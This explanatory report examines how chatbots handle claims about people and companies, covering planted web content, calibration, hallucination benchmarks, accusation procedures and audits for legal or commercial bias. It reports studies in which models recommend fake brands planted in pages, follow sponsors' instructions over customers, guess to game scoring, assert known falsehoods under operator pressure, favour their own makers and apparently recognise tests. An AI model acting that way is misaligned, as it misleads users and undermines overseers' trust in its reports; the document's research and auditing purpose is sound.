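Telling a model to be sceptical, the most obvious defence against planted content, can make it recommend fake brands more often. When Luo and Chen told their twelve models to be careful about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, fake recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers think the warning drew the models' attention to a fake brand they would otherwise have ignored. Reasoning also increased fake recommendations, which fell by 18 and 9 points when the researchers switched it off in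 two models.

Filters were more effective but removed too many legitimate brands. One allowed a brand only if the model could have named it without reading any pages. It removed 95% of the fake brands and 68% of the legitimate ones. Another required a brand to appear on at least four of the ten pages and had similar results. Either filter would hurt a small honest installer more than a famous one.

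Source weighting removed no legitimate recommendations and reduced fake ones from 50.4% to 42.1% across six open models. The researchers ranked pages from edited publications and brands' own websites first, shops next and user-written pages last. This should work better for factual claims such as Tarnbeck's fine, because the regulator's own decision is clearly the best source for that, while no equivalent source exists for the best installer in a county. A drawback in this case is that the weighting also pushes down forums where real customers complain about slow repairs.

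Spam rules are hard to apply to the same forums. Search Engine Journal describes Cornell Tech research on how a stranger's comment can plant a recommendation on a page whose author never made one. Removing the whole page would punish the author, so the developer would have to judge the comment separately.

A simple request from the user was very effective against sponsored instructions. When Maier and colleagues had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Developers could have the model compare the options by default before it recommends one. But the two flights in the test had reliable prices and differed mainly in cost, whereas a table based on planted reviews would only make those reviews look more credible.

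Instructions to put the customer first are less dependable. They worked to some extent on most of the models Wu and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. A business that adds such an instruction has to test whether it works on the model it uses.

Labels are still worth having, even though they did little to change what people chose. They roughly doubled people's accuracy in spotting promoted books, the law may require them, and they let outsiders count how often sponsors appear. For unpaid promotion, the equivalent of a label is naming the source. "Tarnbeck ranks itself first on its own website" gives the homeowner a good reason to keep looking, and Tarnbeck would have little basis for calling it false.

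## Keeping claims about people and companies calibrated

A user can judge a chatbot's source if it names one, but when a claim comes from the model's weights, the user has little to go on except how sure the answer sounds. That helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The developer also needs calibration to decide which claims are too doubtful for the model to make.

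### Measuring calibration

Staff need a set of claims they can check and a confidence figure for each. They can get that figure by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability it assigned to its own words, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer stays the same.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 claims about company directors, and public records show that 78 are true. The model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. The Wilson interval for 78 in 100 runs from about 69% to 85%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

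Confidence normally varies from claim to claim, so staff group the claims into bands, such as 80% to 90%. They find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more claims. This average is the expected calibration error. It can be low even when the model is poorly calibrated, because caution about famous directors may offset overconfidence about obscure ones in the same band. Staff should therefore measure calibration separately for half-familiar names like Venn's.

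The Brier score judges each claim on its own. If *q* is the model's confidence and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the score is the average of (*q* − *y*)², and lower is better. In the example, each true claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is

(78 × 0.01 + 22 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.186

If the model had been 78% confident in every claim, it would have scored 0.172. The difference from its actual score, about 0.014, is the square of the 12-point gap. The remaining 0.172 comes from the model's failure to tell its true claims from its false ones. A model that gives every claim 78% is perfectly calibrated here, but a developer can't use its figures to keep the claim about the regulator's fine and drop the one about the conviction.

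The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after learning from raw text and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

### When an answer is worth giving

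Suppose a true claim is worth 1 point to the people affected, a false one costs *c* points, and silence is worth nothing. If the probability that the claim is true is *p*, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 90% if a false claim does nine times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 99 times as much. The threshold might be near 50% for Tarnbeck's founding date and near 99% for a claim that someone was convicted of fraud.

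The rule works only if the confidence figures are right. With *c* = 5 the threshold is 83%, so the overconfident model would make all 100 of its claims. Its confidence figures imply an average gain of 0.4 points per claim, but it would lose 0.32 on average because 22 of the claims are false.

Silence can also do harm, for example when a homeowner is about to pay a deposit to a firm that a regulator has just fined. If the penalty for silence is *s* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*) / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 9 and *s* = 1, it is 80% instead of 90%. Nobody has good measurements of *c* or *s* for claims about people, so developers have to choose them. A developer that penalises false criticism more than false praise will bias its answers towards flattery.

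### How ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give a mark for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. Kalai, whose co-authors include other OpenAI researchers, compares the models to students taking such a test, who score best by guessing when they don't know the answer.

A model taking a 100-question test might be certain to get 60 answers right and have a one-in-five chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those, it can expect 68 right answers, against 60 if it answers "I don't know", so guessing ranks higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 36 on average and abstaining would still score 60.

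Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but under its rubric that answer might still score lower than one with mistakes. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the rule above solved for *c*. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper incorrectly lists 2) and 9 points at 90%.

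*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also explains why errors arise before anyone grades the model. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the model is calibrated in a limited sense. In the paper's test, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, though the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Schrems's complaint about ChatGPT also concerned a birthday.

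A finished chatbot can avoid these errors by declining to answer. There is dispute over how much of the remaining guessing comes from scoring.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai's analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs. The distinction matters in practice because better retrieval can supply missing knowledge but won't remove a reward for guessing.

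A second difficulty is that the proof describes a test-taker trying to maximise its score, and developers don't necessarily train their models on public benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks but adds that developers often train a model with scores from a second model, and those scores can favour long and confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, fixing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

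Kalai and colleagues doubted that extra hallucination tests would change much while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. The testing company Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this concern. It introduced a benchmark that penalizes errors, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and later counted it towards its main ranking of models. The best score at launch was 4.8, on a scale where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a score of 44 on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Models also learned more facts in that time, so the improvement can't all be due to the new scoring.

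### Error and abstention rates in 2026

An error rate means little without the abstention rate. On the September leaderboard, the model with the lowest "hallucination rate", at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals, so a model can score very well by refusing almost everything.

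The next version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the most correct answers. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the published scores and rates. The third uses results from an internal test of 100 hard questions, as reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

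The last two rows are historical results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, some of which, according to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, have a person as the answer. OpenAI published these results alongside Kalai's paper, and The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* repeats the error rates.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
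| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100 hard questions | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini, SimpleQA (2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA (2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The models in these tests had no web search. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than GPT-5 Thinking Mini's, but it made almost three times as many errors.

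Whether Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1 is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about half of what a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses four times what a right one gains, Gemini scores about 40 and Claude −20. The fourfold penalty is much more realistic for claims about real people.

Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience's public questions. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score of 57 was about the same as its predecessor's. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

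OpenAI saw a similar trade-off in April 2025 on PersonQA, its test of public facts about people. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall.

None of the 2026 benchmarks focuses on people like Venn. Their questions all have recorded answers, whereas the right response to most questions about a private person's criminal record is that no reliable information exists. Wang and Song's test with made-up names comes closer. A developer should build its own test set from famous, half-familiar and fictitious names, and publish the right, wrong and declined answers for each group.

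### Training a model to abstain

The simplest method, which needs no training, is to tell the model to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. *Calling the AI bluff*, a test by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI services, asked models to extract details from web pages that didn't contain them. Each page included a decoy, such as the name of a fact-checker where the task asked for the author. The instruction cut invented answers from 70.7% to 20.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 25 invented answers across 36 pages without the instruction and 8 with it.

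The marketplace ran each model only once. These figures cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't measure how many real details the instruction suppressed. The task was also easier than recalling facts about a person, because the evidence was on the page.

In one common training approach, the developer asks the model thousands of questions, several times each, and fine-tunes it to decline those it usually gets wrong. The aim is to connect refusal to the internal signals of familiarity that models already have. The developer has to repeat this for each new model, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for the next.

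Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward was *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the subtracted term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore earns more by being right more often and by stating its confidence accurately, and overstating its confidence lowers its average reward. On questions that required combining several facts, the expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy.

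That experiment graded answers against known correct ones. Biographies have no such answer key, so a developer would usually rely on another model as judge, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that such judges are often badly overconfident. If the judge is confident that an invented criminal conviction is real, training will reinforce the invention. For claims about people, the judge should at least be given the relevant records.

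Results from Itai and colleagues suggest that training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too broadly, so the developer needs to check that it still answers questions about documented crimes.

### Checking a draft answer

Training can miss some of a model's errors, so it makes sense to check its answers too. One check that needs no outside information is to ask the model the same question perhaps ten times in separate conversations and compare the answers, since invented details often vary.

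Comparing wording would be misleading, because "Leeds Crown Court in 2016" and "in 2016, at the Crown Court in Leeds" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* by having a model group answers with the same meaning. They then calculated

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers agree, *H* is 0. If they fall into five groups of two, it is ln 5, or about 1.6. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.69.

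At 0.79, the measure is useful for choosing which answers to check, but it isn't reliable enough to justify publishing an accusation. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

Another check is to ask about each claim separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those models are old, but it is still sensible for a checking system to test each claim in a new conversation that doesn't include the original answer.

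Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafted a biography, wrote questions to test its facts, answered them separately and revised the draft. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. More than a quarter of the facts still lacked support, so a model's own memory is a weak basis for writing about people.

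A stronger system checks claims against documents. It fetches pages about the person, drafts an answer and splits the draft into single claims. "Tarnbeck's director, Orla Venn, was fined in March 2025" contains at least three: that Venn is the director, that Venn was fined, and that the fine came in March 2025. The system then compares each claim with the exact passage that should support it, and removes or corrects any that fail. In this example, it would find that the regulator fined the company rather than Venn, an error that checking the sentence as a whole might miss.

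The checker will sometimes accept false claims and reject true ones. Suppose it catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Of the 100 claims in the first example, it would reject about four true claims and let through about 74 true claims and 2 false ones, so the share that is true would rise from 78% to 97%. In practice the checker may do worse.

Long answers need a stricter standard for each claim. If ten claims each have a 99% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2, an older model, were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error.

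### Wording that matches the evidence

A model that is unsure of a detail can sometimes make a less precise claim instead of saying nothing. If it is sure of the year the regulator fined Tarnbeck, 2025, but not the month, it can give only the year. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and may be all the user needs.

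Words such as "probably" should also have a consistent meaning. Staff can collect 200 claims that the model introduced with "probably" and check how many are true. If only 55% are, the word is too strong for how the model uses it. Staff have to record the wording separately from whether the claim is true. The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) do this by telling the grader to ignore any language about confidence and judge only the answer. Under those instructions, a random guess counts as an attempt however much the model hedges it.

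Percentages are more exact but can sound absurd, as in Kalai's example of being "1/365 certain" of a birthday. They can also suggest a precision the model doesn't have. For most readers, the reason for the doubt is more useful than a number. For example, "One trade magazine reported this in 2024, and I found no other source" gives a homeowner something to check.

Hedging works badly for accusations. "Venn may have a fraud conviction" is calibrated if the model thinks a conviction is fairly likely, but a homeowner could easily take it as a reason not to hire the company. The chatbot should therefore first check whether the evidence is strong enough to mention the accusation at all, and if it isn't, leave the accusation out rather than hedge it.

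### A procedure for serious accusations

A 99% threshold is hard to verify because few developers have hundreds of checked accusations about obscure people to test it on. For accusations of crime, sexual misconduct, fraud and the like, requiring a particular kind of evidence is safer than trusting the model's confidence. The chatbot should make such a claim only after four steps.

1. Identify the person. The source must match the person in the question on details besides the name, such as employer, town or age. If the system is only 90% sure of the match, even a perfect source leaves a one-in-ten chance of accusing the wrong person. If several people fit, the chatbot should ask which one the user means.
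2. Require a source. A court record or a regulator's decision is best, followed by a report from an established news organisation that names the person. The model's memory doesn't count, and neither do several pages that copied the same story.
3. State the stage of the case. A complaint, an investigation, an arrest, a charge and a conviction are different facts, and evidence for one doesn't support the next. A civil settlement is not a conviction either.
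4. Give the date and the outcome. The system should search specifically for an acquittal, an appeal or a dropped charge, because the first reports of a case usually get more coverage than its end. If it finds no outcome, the answer should make that clear.

If a jury had acquitted Venn, a good answer would be: "Prosecutors charged Orla Venn, the director of Tarnbeck Solar, with fraud in May 2024. A jury acquitted Venn in February 2025."

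The procedure also has to cover accusations in the user's question. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly in only 80% of test cases. If a homeowner asks why a court convicted Venn, the chatbot should check whether there was a conviction before it discusses reasons. Business customers shouldn't be able to switch the procedure off through their instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it recognised as false when such instructions pushed it to, partly because it judged that the falsehoods would do little harm.

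This procedure omits some true accusations. Suppose users ask about 100 people who have committed serious wrongdoing. If the system finds an acceptable source for 70 of them and can confirm the identity of 80% of those, it will answer only 56 of the 100 questions. These figures are invented, and a developer should measure its own rates by running the procedure on people with documented convictions.

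The losses will be uneven. A guilty person with a common name is harder to identify, and many courts don't put their records online. Someone who bullied employees but never faced proceedings may leave no record that meets the standard, even if a dozen former colleagues would confirm the bullying. Careful investigative journalism can fill some of these gaps, which is a good reason to accept it as a source rather than insist on a court judgment.

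The developer can reduce the harm by limiting the procedure to serious accusations and giving users a helpful reply when it can't confirm one. The chatbot can give Tarnbeck's opening hours without a court record, and the regulator's fine should be easy to confirm because the decision is public. When the system can't confirm a conviction, the chatbot should say it found no reliable record, name the registers it searched, and tell the homeowner where to ask next. It shouldn't claim that Venn has a clean record, because a failed search is weak evidence of innocence when the records are incomplete.

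## Testing whether legal and commercial pressure has biased a model

A model's claims can all be well calibrated while its answers still favour whoever threatens its developer. Suppose the developer deducts 9 points for a false criticism and 1 for false praise, and awards 1 for a true claim of either kind. Under the threshold rule for calibrated claims, the model must then be more than 90% sure to criticise but only more than 50% sure to praise. If it is 80% sure both that a regulator fined Tarnbeck and that Tarnbeck won an award for its installations, it mentions the award and omits the fine.

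### Why a calibration score misses this

A model might be 80% sure of each of 100 claims about solar companies, 50 favourable and 50 critical, with 40 of each 50 true. If it states all the favourable claims and omits all the critical ones, its calibration on the claims it states is perfect, because it was 80% sure and 80% of them were true. That measurement leaves out the 40 true criticisms. To find them, staff have to start from a list of known facts and check which ones are missing from the model's answers.

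False criticism should count as somewhat worse than false praise. An invented fraud conviction could ruin Orla Venn, while undeserved praise for a company's website harms hardly anyone. But false praise can also lose people money, for example if a homeowner pays a deposit to a failing installer. Legal risk distorts the balance because it penalizes only false criticism. Tarnbeck can sue over a false criticism, whereas the homeowner will rarely find out what the chatbot left out.

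The penalty for a false criticism also differs between companies. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* warns that courts will probably treat a failure to act after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard, so a complaint letter makes it riskier to criticise the company that sent it. Suppose the developer now loses 9 points for a false criticism of Tarnbeck, which has sent a letter, and 3 for a false criticism of a rival that has never complained. The model must then be 90% sure before it criticises Tarnbeck, but only 75% sure before it criticises the rival. If it is 80% sure that a regulator fined both companies, it mentions only the rival's fine, and a homeowner comparing the two will tend to choose Tarnbeck.

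Few developers would write such weightings down. They set them indirectly, through the filters they add, the examples they train on and the complaints they give in to.

### Evidence that liability causes excessive removal

Most of the evidence comes from websites that host other people's posts. Under a notice-and-takedown system, a host can avoid liability by removing material after a complaint. The host earns almost nothing by keeping a lawful post but may be sued for keeping an unlawful one. Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) calls the result a "rational bias towards over-removal".

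Researchers have tested how internet companies respond to legal pressure by sending them flawed complaints. In 2004 Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put a text by the writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, on sites hosted by ten internet providers. Nas then complained that the text infringed copyright, and seven providers removed it. In 2011 Rishabh Dara sent flawed notices to seven companies operating in India, and six removed more than they had to.

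One larger study, by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), sampled more than 108 million real copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% pointed to material that plainly did not match the work in question, and about 28% were of doubtful validity. These figures show how much checking a careful company would have to do, but not how often companies wrongly removed material.

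The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) keeps a list of such studies and notes that most concern copyright, probably because there is far more data about it. It adds that companies are especially likely to give in if they can't afford lawyers or if the law protecting them is unclear. Leading AI developers can afford lawyers, but the law protecting them is unclear.

There is less evidence about other kinds of speech. Germany's NetzDG law allowed fines of up to €50 million against social media companies, and the lawyer Daphne Keller predicted in a Hoover Institution essay that laws like this would increase wrongful removals. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a later study in which only a small percentage of the removed comments were illegal. That fits her prediction but doesn't prove it, because the companies'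 own rules also ban some offensive but legal comments.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) extends the argument about excessive removal to chatbots, though without measuring it. The incentives are similar and could be worse in one way. When a host removes a post, its author may notice and object, but nobody wrote the chatbot's sentence about Tarnbeck's fine, so nobody has a personal reason to defend it. In *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, Ardia describes hosts as having a "fragile commitment" to the speech they carry. A developer has some commercial reason to keep answers useful, but it is unlikely to lose a customer over one missing fine.

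### What tests of models have found

No published study seems to have tested whether models write more gently about people and companies that sue or complain than about similar ones that don't. The closest evidence covers how models write about politicians, sponsors and their own makers.

The most direct test is by Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked about them in 25 ways, such as whether the story was right or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They then fitted the equation

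*Y* = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

*Y* is how favourable the answer is, and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the wording of the question, because some models give more favourable answers about everyone and some scandals are worse than others. χ is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so θ is how much more favourable a model's answers are when they are about its maker. ε is what remains unexplained.

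θ, which would be 1 for total loyalty, was 0.148 for xAI's models (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale), 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. The effect was not significant for Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read a customer's complaint about waiting over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and recommended keeping the subscription.

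At each of the four companies with loyal models, the newest model was the least loyal. That could be real progress, or the newer models may have recognised the test. Two Claude models wrote in at least 23 answers that a story might be a test or a fake.

Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended this, caused it by accident, or did neither. Their average combines missing facts with soft language, so it doesn't show how the models favoured their makers. Each model was also given the story, so the study doesn't show whether it would have mentioned the scandal otherwise.

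*Value Leakage* (2026) asked models forecasting questions about the companies that made them. Another model then checked whether each model mentioned its conflict of interest in its answer and in its reasoning. An audit should include the same check, because a bias does less damage when the model discloses it.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, now old, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They separated refusals from silent omissions, in which a model left out an achievement or accusation that at least 80% of the models included. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of 310 figures born in one group of developed countries.

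Models with high refusal rates usually had low omission rates, and vice versa. The Chinese chatbot Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look open. Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. State pressure is a plausible cause, but Noels and colleagues could not establish intent. Models with high omission rates also tended to write shorter answers, and the study didn't correct for length.

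Models may resist pressure that they can see. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models played auditors while other people challenged their estimates. They gave way to the partner in charge, to colleagues and to a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they resisted the client's finance chief. Offering a career reward made them revise less, and they described it as a threat to their independence. These results are mildly encouraging for cases where a user pastes in a threat from a company's lawyers, but they don't apply when a legal letter led the developer to retrain the model, because the model would have no information about the letter.

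Paid placement can change which products a model buys. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated shop. Sponsored placement alone cut the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, its purchases rose from 0 in 60 to 48 in 60. This is a good design for an audit because only the product's paid position changed. But the sellers paid the shop, not the model's developer, so the result isn't evidence that developers favour their own advertisers.

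### Why liability is still worth having

Venn could fairly object that this evidence mostly concerns lawful speech disappearing. Without liability, a company may have little reason to correct a false accusation. Hsia argues in *Twitter Trouble* that American immunity leaves websites with no incentive to remove defamatory content, and compares how often Twitter withheld content on request in different countries. This comparison is weak evidence because Hsia assumes that a higher removal rate means a better law, even though the rate would also rise if Twitter removed thousands of accurate posts.

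*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that developers should expect liability when a defective design leads a model to publish something defamatory. It cites Starbuck's allegation that Meta refused to correct its chatbot's claims. The allegation was never tested in court because Meta settled.

The best evidence is what companies did when people complained. Google, which was legally immune, left O'Kroley's misleading snippet up, and it took no action over the false claims about the professor in Aachen until a court banned them. These cases show that someone with a good complaint can't rely on goodwill, but they can't show how often companies refuse, because people whose complaints succeed quickly don't go to court.

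Liability therefore helps Venn by getting an invented conviction removed, but it probably harms homeowners, who lose true information about other companies. A developer can measure both effects.

### Designing the audit

The audit compares entities that complained, sued or paid with similar ones that did not. The two groups should match in country, industry, size, amount of news coverage, and the seriousness and age of the bad facts about them. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) found in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, using 1.9 billion data points, that models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. So if most of the companies that complained were Western software firms and most of the others were drug makers, the audit would find a bias even if no complaint had any effect.

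Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, companies may complain because a model already treats them harshly. The auditor should therefore test the model on both groups before and after the complaints and compare the changes. Suppose the rate at which the model omits true criticism rises from 20% to 31% for companies that complained and from 20% to 23% for the others. If the 3-point rise for the others comes from a new version that is more cautious about everyone, the complaints account for about 8 points of the 11-point rise.

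Testers need a list of documented facts about each entity, with good and bad facts of similar importance. For Tarnbeck, these might be the fine and an independent safety certificate. The list should also include any false claims in circulation, such as the claim that Venn was convicted. Noels and colleagues relied on what most models mentioned, which would fail here if every developer had received the same letter. Court records, regulators' decisions and established news reports are a better standard.

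The questions should resemble what people really ask. An open question ("Tell me about Tarnbeck Solar"), a request for advice ("Should I pay them a deposit?") and a direct question ("Has a regulator ever fined them?") test different things. If a regulator has fined the company, leaving that out of a two-sentence description may be reasonable, but leaving it out of advice about a deposit is much harder to defend.

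The auditor then scores four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The records contradict the answer | "Orla Venn has a fraud conviction" |
| Omission | The answer leaves out a documented fact that matters to the question | It recommends paying the deposit without mentioning the fine |
| Hedging | The answer expresses more doubt than the evidence justifies | "Tarnbeck may have had regulatory issues" |
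| Refusal | The model declines, or a filter stops the answer | "I can't discuss this company" |

A single score for false claims and omissions could hide the effect of a fix. If a new filter cut false claims from 4% to zero but raised omissions from 20% to 30%, the developer could truthfully announce that its model's answers had become more accurate. Different kinds of omission also need separate scores. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models that mentioned a sponsored flight left out its price in 21% of cases on average, but left out the sponsorship about three times as often.

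The omission rate covers only the questions a model answers, so it can stay the same while refusals reduce the number of users who learn a fact. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and omits the fine in 20 of them, so 80 users learn about it. After a change, it refuses 30 questions and omits the fine in 14 of the other 70. The omission rate is still 20%, but only 56 users learn about the fine. The auditor should also report how many users learn about the fine.

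*Jagged Judges* (2026) includes five-point scales that an auditor could adapt. Its hedging scale runs from none to extreme, and its refusal scale runs from doing exactly what the user asked to declining without offering any help. An auditor can also compare the wording of refusals. Identical refusals to many different questions probably come from a filter outside the model, while varied refusals are more likely to come from training.

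Graders, human or machine, should not know which companies complained, and replacing the names before grading helps. The auditor should also check a sample of scores by hand, because small technical faults can greatly change the result. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight tests, they first limited the grading model to 64 tokens. The model used them all on its private reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every answer as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, while the original results suggested about 65%. The software also stored some models' answers as blank because they arrived in a field it didn't read. In an audit that tests for silence, such blanks would look like refusals.

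### How many entities the audit needs

Suppose a model omits 20% of true criticisms about companies that never complained, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 30% for those that did. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With one result per company, the number needed in each group is about

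*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 companies in each group. Detecting a rise to 40% would take only about 80, and detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,090.

Comparing Tarnbeck with only one rival, using 290 questions about each, would show quite precisely that the model treats the two companies differently, but it couldn't show why. The difference could arise because the rival is older, better known or based in a town with a better newspaper.

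Asking several questions about each company does help a little. If *m* is the number of questions per company and ρ is how strongly answers about the same company resemble each other, from 0 to 1, the number of companies needed is

*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*

With 20 questions per company and ρ = 0.5, the audit needs about 152 companies per group instead of 290. Adding more questions cannot bring that number below 145.

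Comparing the groups' changes over time takes about as many companies as comparing the groups once if each company's earlier and later results correlate at 0.5. It takes up to twice as many if those results are unrelated. Close matching can reduce the number somewhat.

Scoring four outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If the outcomes were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time. Finke and Casper registered their main tests in advance and applied a stricter standard because there were seven of them. An auditor can do the same, but meeting the stricter standard will require testing more companies.

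Most demands are private, and only the developer has the full list of who has complained and who pays it, so outsiders may struggle to find even 150 companies that have complained to one developer. They can still look for large effects, but a study of 30 companies that finds no difference doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

### Safeguards inside the developer

The people who decide complaints shouldn't know whether a company advertises with the developer or buys its services. If somebody in sales contacts them about a complaint, they should record the contact. Public promises about advertising don't cover customers who buy only services. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects several such promises, including Anthropic's promise that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers and Perplexity's statement that advertisers can't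 pay to appear among its related products. A developer could keep promises like these and still quietly leave a fine against a large customer out of its model's answers, if that customer buys no adverts.

Written rules are not enough either. *TourMart* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing AI travel agents, points out that outsiders can't check a company's internal instructions to its model, and that such instructions can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. The usual commercial test, which compares how many people buy under two versions, doesn't help, because it counts a sale the same whether the model recommended a better product for the customer or a more profitable one.

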